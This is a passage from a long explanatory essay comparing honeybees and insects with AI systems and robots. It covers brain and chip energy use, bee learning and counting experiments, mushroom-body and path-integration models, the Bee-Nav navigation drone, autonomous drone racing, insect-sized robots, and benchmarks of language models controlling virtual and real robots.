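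Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied later that month. He said he used the report as a rough check on whether transformative AI this century was plausible, rather than to pick a year, and thought it useful that very different anchors all made it look fairly likely. Defenders of the method can add that computation is much more closely connected to intelligence than wattage is. Machine vision, speech recognition and language models all improved greatly as researchers used more computation.

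Karnofsky's reply is reasonable, but he concedes a lot. If the anchors only support a statement about the whole century, they can't settle whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060. Shor tried to measure the difference that worried Yudkowsky, and for one simple task the answer could be anything from the bee being more efficient to the machine being tens of thousands of times more efficient. That range is a good reason to doubt any date that depends on converting between brain and machine computation. It is a weaker reason to doubt that enough computing power exists, because an estimate can be badly wrong about the minimum needed and still be large enough.

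### Energy

The human brain uses little power for what it does. In 1948 Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt measured the oxygen entering and leaving the brains of healthy young men, and found that 100 grams of brain used 3.3 millilitres a minute. At that rate, a 1,400-gram brain uses 46 millilitres a minute. Burning sugar releases about 20 joules for each millilitre of oxygen used, so the brain runs on about 15 watts, which people often round up to 20.

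Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient, but at the bottom the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain. Comparing the energy each needs for a whole task avoids having to estimate the brain's FLOP/s.

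Running a trained model can take little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain running at 20 watts uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain would use about 14 times as much energy as Gemini. But a median prompt is a small task, and an AI agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more energy.

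Training uses much more energy. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. At 700 watts per chip, that comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly 6,000 times less.

However, a company can train a model once and then run any number of copies, while every child has to learn to read separately. If Llama answered 100 billion prompts, its training would add about 0.2 watt-hours to each, which is about the same as Google's figure for answering one prompt. The total for the brain also leaves out the energy used during its evolution.

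Scaling down from the human figure gives an estimate for a honeybee's brain of about 14 microwatts by weight, or about 230 microwatts by number of neurons. An H100 at full power uses between 3 million and 50 million times as much. But it also works much faster, so the gap for a single choice in Zhang's maze is far smaller. A fully busy H100 running Lee's network on all five pictures would use about 3.5 millijoules. A third of the bee's brain working for five seconds would use between 0.02 and 0.4 millijoules, which would make the bee roughly 10 to 150 times as efficient.

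The chip comes this close only when it processes thousands of pictures at once in a data centre. A flying robot has to process one view at a time and carry its own power supply. An H100 would drain about 3 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries in an hour, so designers of small drones use chips that draw a few watts instead. Even those chips use at least 10,000 times as much power as a bee's brain.

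## Learning and concepts: bees compared with learning machines

Computers are already fast enough to match a bee's brain, so any advantage bees still have over machines probably lies in how they learn. Srinivasan emphasised how few examples a bee needs. Bees can also learn rules and apply them to things they have never seen, which many scientists once thought only animals with large brains could do.

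### Same and different

*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) describes a 2001 experiment in which Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang and colleagues tested whether honeybees could learn the idea of sameness. A bee passed a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. It found sugar only in the arm that matched the sample. The sample kept changing, so a bee that had only learned to like blue would be wrong half the time.

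The researchers then replaced the colours with black-and-white gratings, one vertical and one horizontal, which the bees hadn't seen in training. The bees chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings did the same with colours, and others transferred the rule between smells and colours. Another group learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample. Groups typically had fewer than ten bees. After about 60 training visits, the bees were right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

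A bee may not need much of a concept to do this. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a model of the bee brain in which neurons respond less strongly to something the bee has just seen or smelled, so the matching arm of the maze produces a weaker response than the other arm. The model only has to learn to go where the response is weaker, and this works for any colour, grating or smell. If real bees do the same, their ability to make the comparison evolved, and training only teaches them whether to approach or avoid a match. They would still be following a rule that works on new things, but the rule would be much easier to learn than it looks.

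That explanation doesn't extend to every rule. In another experiment that Giurfa describes, bees learned to choose a shape above or below a bar, then applied the rule to a shape they had never seen. Bees have also learned two rules at once, one about the position of two images and the other about whether the images differed. When they could satisfy only one rule, they showed no preference for either. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* reports that wild bees can use spatial relationships too, but nobody knew what those bees had learned before the test.

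### Balls and puzzle boxes

Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) had bumblebees move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water, a task unlike anything they do in nature. The bees already knew that sugar water appeared when the ball was in the centre. Ten watched a trained bee move the ball, ten saw it moved by a hidden magnet, and ten had no demonstration. The bees that had watched another bee succeeded in almost every trial, compared with about three-quarters of trials for the magnet group and a third for the group with no demonstration.

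In another test, the demonstrator always moved the furthest of three balls, because the researchers had glued down the other two. The observers usually moved the nearest ball when their turn came, even if it was a different colour. They had evidently learned what result to produce rather than copied each movement.

Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) used a harder task. A bee could turn the lid of their box by pushing a red tab, but only after pushing a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward. Untrained colonies had access to such boxes for up to 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by rewarding the first push and then gradually withdrawing that reward. Of 15 bees that then watched a demonstrator, five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first push.

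Five bees is a small number, and a demonstrator may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the blue tab. But the experiment shows that bees can learn from one another a behaviour they seem unable to invent. They may also be more inventive than these colonies suggest, since Kovac (2026) reports in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* that bumblebees found uses for a Styrofoam ball without training.

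### Do bees count?

Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported in 2018 that honeybees understand zero. They trained bees to choose whichever of two displays had fewer black shapes, each with one to four shapes. When the bees then saw a blank display beside one with a single shape, they chose the blank, as if zero were a smaller number than one.

The difficulty is that displays with more shapes also differ in other ways. Howard's team kept the total black area the same on every display, so the bees couldn't simply look for less black. But if $n$ equal squares share a total area $A$, the combined length of their edges is

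$$4\sqrt{An}$$

One square with an area of 4 square centimetres has 8 centimetres of edge, while four squares with the same total area have 16. A bee could pass the test by choosing the display with less edge. A blank display has no edge, so a bee using this rule would also appear to understand zero.

MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*. They trained 20 honeybees on the same displays, half to choose the one with more shapes and half to choose the one with fewer. The bees needed 41 choices on average to get at least eight out of ten right. With new shapes, they still followed the rule 71.3% of the time.

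The researchers then changed the displays so that number and appearance no longer went together. In one test, every display had two shapes, but some displays had

- longer edges,
- a larger outline around the whole group, and
- higher spatial frequency, which means more changes between dark and light across the picture.

A bee that counted would have had no preference, but 67.5% of the time the bees chose the display whose appearance fitted their training. In the other test, displays with two shapes had more of these visual features than displays with three. The bees chose by number only 36.7% of the time and by appearance the rest. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons that responded only to spatial frequency, and it reproduced the main results of the 2018 study, including the preference for zero.

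Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, including Howard and Giurfa, replied in *Stimuli that fit* (2026) that earlier calculations had left out low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark that bees' blurry vision depends on. When they recalculated using the frequencies a bee can see, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices, and they concluded that bees respond to number itself. Monash University's announcement, *Bees pass the maths test*, presents this as the end of the debate, and Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* quotes the researchers as writing that the bees were engaged in "abstract numerical reasoning". A more modest statement in Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026) says that "some previously proposed low-level visual explanations" are not sufficient.

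The modest version is better supported. The reanalysis is a serious problem for the nine-neuron model, which used only spatial frequency. But edge length and outline changed along with spatial frequency in the 2021 tests, so both remain possible explanations even if spatial frequency is ruled out. A recalculation also doesn't explain why those 20 bees mostly went by appearance when they had to choose between number and appearance.

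Other experiments give some support to counting. Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, found that bees matching displays by number could tell two items from three and three from four, but not four from six. An animal comparing amounts of edge should find four against six about as easy as two against three, because the ratio is the same, so a limit near four looks more like a system for small numbers. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* reports that bumblebees inspect items one after another, as an animal that counts might.

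*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* reports a different kind of experiment, in which bees trained on three items saw the same number on the left and the right. They preferred the left when each side had one item and the right when each had five. The two sides were identical, so the bees could not have used a visual difference between them to choose. But a bee might associate the left with less total edge length as easily as with a smaller number.

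An experiment that presented the same number as sounds, flashes and shapes would be more convincing, because these don't share a property like edge length. Until then, it is safer to say that bees judge quantity and can apply "more" and "less" to new displays. The dispute also affects claims that bees can add and subtract. Giurfa describes bees that learned to choose one more item after a blue sample and one fewer after a yellow one, but these bees might also have been looking for slightly more or less of something other than number.

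### How the mushroom body learns

Bees seem to do much of this learning in the mushroom body. The main steps are well enough understood for a programmer to copy:

1. Signals about a smell or a sight reach a large number of Kenyon cells. Each cell receives a small and apparently random selection of the inputs.
2. Inhibition silences all but the most strongly activated cells, so only a few per cent fire.
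3. The Kenyon cells connect to a much smaller number of output neurons, which push the insect towards approaching or avoiding what it senses.
4. A reward releases a chemical that changes the connections from the cells that have just fired and leaves the others alone.

Octopamine is one of the chemicals that signal reward in bees. Giurfa describes an experiment in which researchers activated a single octopamine neuron just after a bee smelled an odour. The bee learned the odour as if it had tasted sugar. When they activated the neuron before the odour, the bee did not learn the odour.

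Suppose a mushroom body has 1,000 Kenyon cells, each connected with a strength of 1 to an output neuron that makes the insect avoid things. The smell of clover activates 50 cells, so the output neuron receives a signal of 50. The insect then finds nectar, and this single reward halves the strength of those 50 connections. The next time the insect smells clover, the signal is only 25, so it is much less inclined to stay away.

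Now suppose the insect smells lavender, which activates another random 50 cells. On average, only 2.5 of them are cells that clover also activates, so the signal for lavender falls from 50 to 48.75. The insect has learned about clover and hardly changed its response to lavender. If each smell activated 500 cells instead, the two would share 250, and learning about clover would cut the response to lavender by a quarter. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the cells fire and a reward weakens their connections by a fraction $d$, the response to an unrelated smell falls by

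$$f \times d$$

The damage still builds up. After ten rewarded smells, the response to a new one falls to about 78% of its original strength if 5% of the Kenyon cells fire each time. If half of them fire, it falls to about 6%, and the insect would approach almost anything. If only 1% fired, it would take 50 rewarded smells to reduce the response to 78%. A honeybee has more than 300,000 Kenyon cells, so even 1% is a few thousand. The simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues couldn't at first connect a particular smell with punishment because too many of its Kenyon cells responded to each smell.

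The method is fast because the change to each connection depends on only two things, whether its cell has just fired and whether a reward followed. It doesn't require calculating an error and sending it back through many layers, as backpropagation does. A large change to a connection is also unlikely to disrupt other memories, because few of them use the same connection. In an ordinary artificial network, most weights contribute to most answers, so training usually has to change each weight a little at a time.

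Having so many randomly connected cells also lets insects solve problems that can't be solved by adding up what they know about each part. Suppose odours A and B each bring sugar, but their mixture brings none. A bee that added the values of A and B would expect the mixture to be twice as good. Bees can learn this task, probably because the mixture activates some cells that neither odour activates alone, and the bee can learn separately that activity in those cells means no sugar. When researchers blocked the mushroom bodies with an anaesthetic, bees failed to learn it. They could still learn that A and B brought sugar and that a mixture of two other odours did not, a task that only requires adding.

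### Learning to see by moving

The mushroom body can tell two flowers apart only if the visual system sends it a different signal for each, and a bee's eyes have poor resolution. *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, published in *eLife* in 2025, suggests that bees make up for their poor resolution partly by moving. Its designers had observed that bumblebees fly along a pattern and inspect part of it before they choose.

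The model takes five overlapping snapshots as it moves sideways across a pattern. Signals from the earlier snapshots travel more slowly, so all five reach the next layer together. Each of the 50 neurons there can therefore respond to something like a tilted edge moving across the view.

The designers trained the model in two stages. First, it scanned 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes without rewards. Connections changed according to which neurons were active together, and most of the 50 neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles. This didn't happen when the designers scrambled the pictures. In the second stage, they kept those connections constant, added a simplified mushroom body with random wiring, and rewarded the model for choosing one of two patterns.

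| How the model viewed a plus sign and a multiplication sign | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Scanning the lower left corner | At least 98% |
| Scanning the lower half | At least 96% |
| Scanning the lower half too fast | 70% |
| Scanning the whole pattern | 60 to 63% |
| Without moving | 60% |

Scanning part of the pattern worked best because the two signs then produced more distinct activity. The model could also tell a familiar human face from new ones, and it still did better than chance with only 36 neurons in its edge-detecting layer.

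The model makes it plausible that bees need very little machinery to recognise patterns, but it doesn't show that they use this machinery. The designers chose the number of snapshots, the delays and the part of the pattern to scan. The model was also shown each pattern 50 to 100 times during training, often more than a bee needs. Bees can recognise a pattern by the arrangement of differently angled lines in its four quarters, but the model failed completely at this task.

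Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026) took a more practical approach in *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*. They arranged a network in stages like those of an insect's visual system, but trained it by backpropagation on 100,000 unlabelled photographs. Its output resembles a set of Kenyon cells, with about 5% active for any picture. They note that nobody knows how much of an insect's visual system is inherited and how much is shaped by experience, so the first stage of the *eLife* model could represent something inherited or something learned.

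### Fly wiring as a learning machine

If evolution has made insect brains good at learning, their wiring might help machines learn too. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Biological Processing Units* with the connectome of a fruit fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They fixed the strength of each connection based on its number of synapses and trained only the links that carried pictures in and answers out.

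The network reached 98% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 58% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. A comparison network with the same number of trained values and a fixed, random middle scored 97% and 52%. The gain is real but small, and 58% is far below what ordinary image networks achieve. MNIST is also easy enough that a program with no middle layers gets about 92%.

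The comparison can't show that the larva's particular wiring was responsible, because the other network differed in more than its wiring. For example, the larva's brain also sends signals in loops. The researchers didn't test a version with the same neurons but shuffled connections. Another result counts against a special role for the fly's visual circuits. When the researchers fed the pictures through only one group of sensory neurons and trained on few examples, 26 neurons involved in breathing did better than 29 involved in sight.

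They also used the larval network to solve chess puzzles and reported solving 91.7% correctly. But a trained image network processed the board first, and a conventional program searched six moves ahead, so most of the chess ability probably came from those parts.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used much better controls in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, published in October. Using the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, they did the opposite of Yu's team. They fixed the input and output and trained the strength of all 25.6 million connections in between, so only the pattern of which neurons connect came from the fly.

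One version learned to add pairs of numbers with totals up to 100. It got 92.8% of unseen sums right. Networks with rewired connections averaged 67.9%, even though each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. But the fly network's four training runs varied a lot, and the worst scored 78.8%.

Another version learned to describe events on a fly's legs with a vocabulary of 100 words. In one example, strong pressure on the right middle leg came before weak movement on the right front leg. The network had to match this event and its reverse to the right descriptions. It succeeded 61.6% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the rewired networks and one time in six by chance. In a further comparison, the fly's wiring outperformed all 20 rewired networks.

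This is good evidence that something about the wiring helps, but it may be something simple. About 30% of the fly's connections run in both directions between two neurons, and rewiring reduced that to about 0.5%. A random network with as many two-way connections might do just as well, and Cho and colleagues suggest testing this. They also cite a 2026 study of the fly's visual system in which most of the wiring's advantage disappeared under strict controls.

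Neither study shows that a fly could read digits or add. Training adjusted the strength of millions of connections using thousands of labelled examples, while a bee in MaBouDi's experiment needed about 41 choices. The studies test whether insect wiring is a good starting point for machine learning, and leave out how insects learn.

### What each learner starts with

Bees, insect-inspired networks and language models start with very different kinds of preparation.

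| Learner | Supplied beforehand | Learned in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee matching colours | An evolved brain, and its own experience of flying and foraging | Whether to approach a match |
| Scanning model | Hand-designed layers, and edge detectors learned from 100 pictures | Which of two patterns brings a reward |
| Larval network | The wiring and connection strengths of a larva's brain | The links into and out of that brain |
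| Whole-connectome network | The pattern of connections in an adult fly | The strength of every connection |
| Language model given examples in its instructions | Weights trained on an enormous amount of text | How to do the task, until the conversation ends |

Pre-trained machines have probably caught up with bees at recognising new things from a few examples. The network in Shor's comparison did at least as well as Zhang's bees after seeing one picture per category, though it had already trained on tens of thousands of pictures from other categories. A bee's inherited abilities are broad too. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* reports that bumblebees can learn to choose a light by how long it flashes, although flashing lights aren't part of their natural surroundings. Evolution can't have prepared them for that particular task, but it may have given them a general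 sense of time.

Artificial networks used to be clearly weak at learning abstract rules. In 2018 Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre found that standard image networks had great difficulty learning to tell whether two shapes were the same, and often failed when the shapes were new, so bees were ahead on this measure. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks with extensive pre-training could, after further training on thousands of examples, learn the rule and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of shape. Today's leading models go much further and can work out the rules of video games they have never played. These rules are more numerous and complex than the ones bees learn.

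Bees have a clearer advantage in lifelong learning. A forager learns new flowers every few days and changes its habits when they stop producing nectar. A language model can use what it reads in a conversation or saves in notes, but its weights normally stay fixed, so practice doesn't improve its skills as it does a bee's. Engineers could keep training it, but they would risk catastrophic forgetting. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) still lists this among AI's current problems. It suggests that machines lack one or more of six basic functions that all living things share, but this is still a hypothesis.

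A more specific remedy, based on the mushroom body, is to use few cells for each memory and change only those cells' connections. Yang Shen, Sanjoy Dasgupta and Saket Navlakha modelled a program on the fly's mushroom body that learns one category after another. In tests they published in 2023, it forgot less than several standard methods. Nobody has shown that this would work for a language model, which has to combine information about thousands of subjects instead of keeping it separate.

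Insects don't avoid interference completely either. In a study published in 2015, Kathryn Hunt and Lars Chittka trained bumblebees to visit both a plain yellow flower and one with black-and-white rings. Shortly after training, the bees preferred the flower they had learned most recently. A few days later, many of them chose a flower with yellow and white rings, which they had never seen before.

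## Moving, navigating and coping alone: insects compared with robots and AI agents

A bee that has learned which flowers hold nectar must still reach them and get home again. A honeybee can forage several kilometres from its hive, wander from flower to flower, then fly back in an almost straight line. Desert ants do much the same on foot. Some robots now match some of these abilities, and autonomous drones have beaten professional racing pilots. But the machines usually have help that an insect lacks, such as a map, a known course or a computer on the ground.

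### How an insect keeps track of home

A foraging insect keeps a running estimate of the direction and distance to its nest. Biologists call this path integration. If the insect travels a distance $d_i$ in direction $\theta_i$ on each leg of its journey, with angles measured from east, then

$$\text{home vector} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

Suppose a bee flies 120 metres east from its hive, then 80 metres north and 60 metres west. It is now 60 metres east and 80 metres north of the hive, so its home vector is 60 metres west and 80 metres south. The hive is √(60² + 80²) = 100 metres away, 37° west of south, so the bee can fly straight home instead of retracing its 260-metre route.

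Bees find their direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and judge distance by how fast the ground seems to move past. Desert ants rely more on their steps to judge distance. In a 2006 experiment, researchers glued stilts to the legs of ants that had walked 10 metres to some food. The ants took longer steps on the way back and went about 15 metres before looking for the nest.

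Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*, proposed how a bee could do the sum. They recorded from neurons in the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, and found that signals about direction and speed meet there. They then used the anatomy of nearby cells to design a circuit. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, give its equations. It works like this:

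1. Eight compass cells represent directions 45° apart. The pattern of activity across them depends on which way the bee is facing.
2. Sixteen integrator cells, two for each direction, receive a signal that grows with the bee's speed. The compass cells inhibit the integrators for the bee's current heading most, so the integrators for the opposite direction gain most.
3. Two sets of steering cells compare the integrators' pattern with the current heading, one set after shifting the pattern a step to the left and the other after shifting it a step to the right. The bee turns towards the side with the better match.

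For the three-leg journey, a simplified version without noise would store these totals, in metres:

| Integrator | After 120 m east | After 80 m north | After 60 m west |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | −120 | −120 | −60 |
| North-east | −85 | −141 | −99 |
| North | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| North-west | 85 | 28 | −14 |
| West | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| South-west | 85 | 141 | 99 |
| South | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| South-east | −85 | −28 | 14 |

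South-west ends with the highest total, and south has a higher total than west, so home lies slightly south of south-west. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so in the full model every integrator starts at half its maximum and rises or falls from there.

If the bee faces south, the hive is 37° to its right. The match is better in the steering cells for a right turn, so the bee turns right. As it flies home, the totals return to their starting level. Near the hive the totals give almost no direction, so the model insect wanders around the spot, much as real insects search when they expect to be at the nest.

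The compass and speed signals come from recordings in bees, but the rest of the circuit is a proposal. Stone and colleagues suggest that the circuit's more basic function is to compare an animal's current heading with its desired one, and that path integration may have evolved from that. *I2Bot*, a software tool for simulating insect navigation, already uses a version of the circuit to steer a simulated six-legged ant home.

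### Remembering food and correcting mistakes

Insects also use path integration to return to food. Le Moël and colleagues added a hypothetical memory neuron to the circuit. It stores the home vector when the insect finds food. When the insect leaves the nest again, the neuron subtracts the stored vector from the current one. The steering cells then respond as if the insect were on the far side of the nest from the food, so steering "home" takes it to the food. In 827 simulated trials, the insect always got home, and it got back to the food 94% of the time.

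With two such memories, the circuit produces shortcuts. Suppose one patch of flowers is 60 metres east and 80 metres north of the hive, and another is 40 metres west and 80 metres north. A bee at the first patch that switches to its memory of the second will fly 100 metres due west, along a path it has never taken. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports that bumblebees have 15 to 20 neurons on each side of the brain with the right anatomy to store these memories. If each neuron stores one vector, the number of neurons limits how many places a bee can remember this way.

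An insect can't detect errors in its path integration from path integration alone. A bee whose compass is off by 5° on the way home will miss the hive by about 9 metres after a 100-metre flight, and by 87 metres after a kilometre. If a researcher carries a desert ant from a feeder to unfamiliar ground, it walks in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, then searches for its nest in the wrong place.

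Insects use sight to correct these errors. A honeybee makes short learning flights around the hive before it starts to forage. It later uses the landmarks it memorised to adjust its course, the roboticist Guido de Croon told Scientific American. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* (Sun, Yue and Mangan, 2020) suggests how the brain might combine the two kinds of guidance. In the model, the mushroom body helps the insect recognise familiar views, and the central complex switches between sources of guidance depending on the surroundings.

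When an insect arrives home, its home vector should be zero, so anything left over is accumulated error. Le Moël and colleagues' model uses this leftover vector to adjust its memory of where the food was. When it corrected for half the error, the model reproduced the behaviour of ants that researchers had moved before their journey home. On leaving the nest again, those ants headed for a point between the old food site and the place where they had been released.

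### Insect navigation on small drones

De Croon's group has built a drone that navigates in a similar way. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Bee-Nav. The drone first makes a learning flight near home and photographs its surroundings in every direction. Path integration gives a home vector for each photograph, and a small neural network learns to predict the vector from the photograph. The drone can then fly far away, come straight back by path integration, and use the network to find its way over the last few metres.

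The method works only if path integration brings the drone back to the area it has learned. In simulations based on the real drone's errors, that area had to cover 3.84% of the whole flight area for 99% of returns to end inside it. Ou and colleagues repeated the calculation with rough estimates of insects' accuracy and got 3.4% for honeybees and 7.6% for desert ants. By this measure, the drone's path integration is about as accurate as an insect's.

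In the real world, the drone came within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. At a large outdoor site, where it flew at least 200 metres before turning back, it succeeded on 80% of flights in light wind and 50% in strong wind. These percentages come from only four or five flights in each setting.

The drone had no map, but a laptop on the ground trained its network for every flight outside the smallest indoor arena. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), this took two or three minutes for the smaller network and 30 minutes for the larger one needed outdoors. The drone could also learn on board, but the researchers tested this only in an arena 10 metres across. At the large outdoor site, they had to put objects on the ground because there were no landmarks nearby. The drone can learn only one home, and it has no plan for searching if it fails to find that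 home.

A bee does more than this, over longer distances and in worse conditions. But Bee-Nav is strong evidence that navigating like an insect doesn't require an ability machines lack. Its larger network takes up 42 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the memory a detailed map needs.

Opteran, co-founded by the bee researcher James Marshall, sells navigation technology based on the same kind of research. In 2020 it said it had flown a drone weighing less than 250 grams with all the computing on board, using fewer than 10,000 pixels from a single panoramic camera. A honeybee's two eyes have roughly that many facets. But Opteran chose the demonstration and reported the figures itself, and they don't show how often the drone gets lost.

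### Drones against racing pilots

Autonomous drones can now fly fast enough to beat champion human pilots. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift used an onboard camera to see the course and did its computing on board. It learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which the researchers improved with measurements from real flights.

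Swift knew the position of every gate beforehand. This was fair to the pilots, who had a week to practise on the course, but it matters more in a comparison with insects, because a bee can fly through a hedge it has never seen.

In Abu Dhabi in April 2025, an autonomous drone beat human pilots in an official race for the first time. European Space Agency researchers had worked on its AI (ESA, 2025). Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* adds that the Dutch team's drone used a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 kilometres an hour, about four times as fast as a honeybee.

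The humans won the next championship, in January 2026. According to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026), the autonomous drones carried one camera and a motion sensor, with no satellite positioning or laser scanner. The fastest completed a lap in 12.03 seconds. It then met the world champion, Minchan Kim, in a best-of-nine final. After eight races they had four wins each. In the last race the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover, so Kim won.

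In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), a researcher on the losing team said the difference between the human pilot and her team's drone was the ability to recover. The drone could also lose control in lighting it hadn't trained for, or when another drone disturbed the air nearby. In a race between four autonomous drones earlier that day, two hit gates almost at once, another flew off course, and only one finished.

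*On Your Own* (2026) describes a drone that matched professional pilots in an arena with no external tracking equipment. Drones no longer need that equipment to fly at this level, but they are still specialists, whereas a bee routinely flies in changing light and crowded air and usually keeps flying after it bumps into a leaf.

### Robots as small as insects

These drones are all much larger than a bee. The Bee-Nav drone's small computer alone weighs about 46 grams, at least as much as 400 honeybees. Insect-sized robots can fly well, but only with equipment they can't carry.

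In January 2025, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a 750-milligram robot with flapping wings had hovered for 1,000 seconds. Most earlier robots lighter than a gram had managed less than ten seconds, partly because their joints wore out. In December, the same laboratory reported that an improved controller had enabled one of its robots to do ten somersaults in 11 seconds. In both cases, the robot got its power through a wire, cameras around the room tracked its position, and an external computer calculated its wing movements.

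These robots show that engineers know how to control a very small flying body, but fitting everything on board is still difficult. *TinySense* (2025) reports a 78-milligram set of sensors for such robots, which is most of the weight of a honeybee. When the paper appeared, no aircraft lighter than a gram had hovered for long without outside help to sense its position.

Power is an even bigger problem. In 2019 a Harvard team flew a 259-milligram robot without a power cable, using solar cells under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight, but its flights lasted less than a second. Sugar stores nearly 20 times as much energy per gram as a lithium-ion battery. An insect-sized robot with a perfect program for finding flowers would still have no practical way to power a morning's search.

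### Language models in charge of a body

A language model's ability to write a program to control a drone doesn't show how well the model itself copes with physical space. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three models in Animal-AI, a virtual arena with tasks based on experiments with animals. In each task, the player had to find coloured balls that stood for food. The simplest tasks only required moving towards a ball. Harder ones required going round walls, remembering a ball that had rolled out of sight, or using an object as a tool.

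The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, succeeded at some of the easiest tasks but at very few of the harder ones. Children aged six to ten did better at every level of difficulty. The best programs from a 2019 competition did at least as well as the models, though their designers had trained them for this arena. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

The way the models controlled their movement explains part of the result. A model had to write a short list of commands, such as "turn 180 degrees", and saw a new picture only after the whole list had finished, so it could turn past a ball without seeing it. It also had at most 30 turns to issue commands, and it started each task with no memory of the others, while the children could learn as they went. The test showed a large gap between the models and children, but it has not been tried on insects.

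*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a real robot, a wheeled base similar to a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot had a map, and its standard software could drive to a chosen point, avoid obstacles and dock with a charger. The language model only had to decide what to do next in order to deliver some butter. Three people did the same tasks by controlling the robot through a web page, without seeing the building first.

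| Task | Best model's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that someone has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms that they have the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach a distant place in several short drives | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

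The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while the people averaged 95%. Each model tried each task only five times, so a score of 20% means one success. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the 60% for short drives to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when a wall was in the way, and repeated failures sometimes left the robot round the corner by accident. A version of Gemini with extra training for controlling robots averaged only 27%.

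The robot also drove off some stairs. The model had detected them and moved the robot closer to photograph them as a warning, but misjudged the distance. Insects rarely make mistakes like that, though they would also fail most of this test, because waiting for someone to confirm a delivery is a human custom.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these two tests. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 video games rose so fast in 2026 that the two tests' results, from 2024 and 2025, may badly understate how well current models would do on them. But video game scores don't show how much better those models would be at avoiding stairs.

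Most robots with language models leave detailed movements to another program, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements of the arms and grippers. Sharrock and colleagues think this program is what limits current demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher, but it is improving. The company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, and later that year that one had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that most of the current excitement is about handling objects, and that tests of robots that move around are particularly slow to build and run. Independent evidence is therefore weakest for moving around, which is what insects do best.

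### Lasting for days without help

A honeybee typically survives about a week once it starts to forage. In that time it finds its own food, avoids many spiders and storms, keeps flying with worn wings, and learns new places as flowers come and go. Several machines last much longer, but they do only some of these things.

| Machine | Finds its own energy | Avoids danger | Copes with damage | Learns a new area |
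|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-Nav drone | No | Not tested | No | Yes, around one home |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No, it uses a charger that people supply | Mostly, indoors | No | Yes, indoors |
| Ocean drone | Yes, from sun and wind | Partly, with people watching | Partly, because it is sturdy | No |
| Mars rover | No, it carries a nuclear power source | Yes, it steers round rocks | Partly, with engineers' help | Yes, but people choose its goals |

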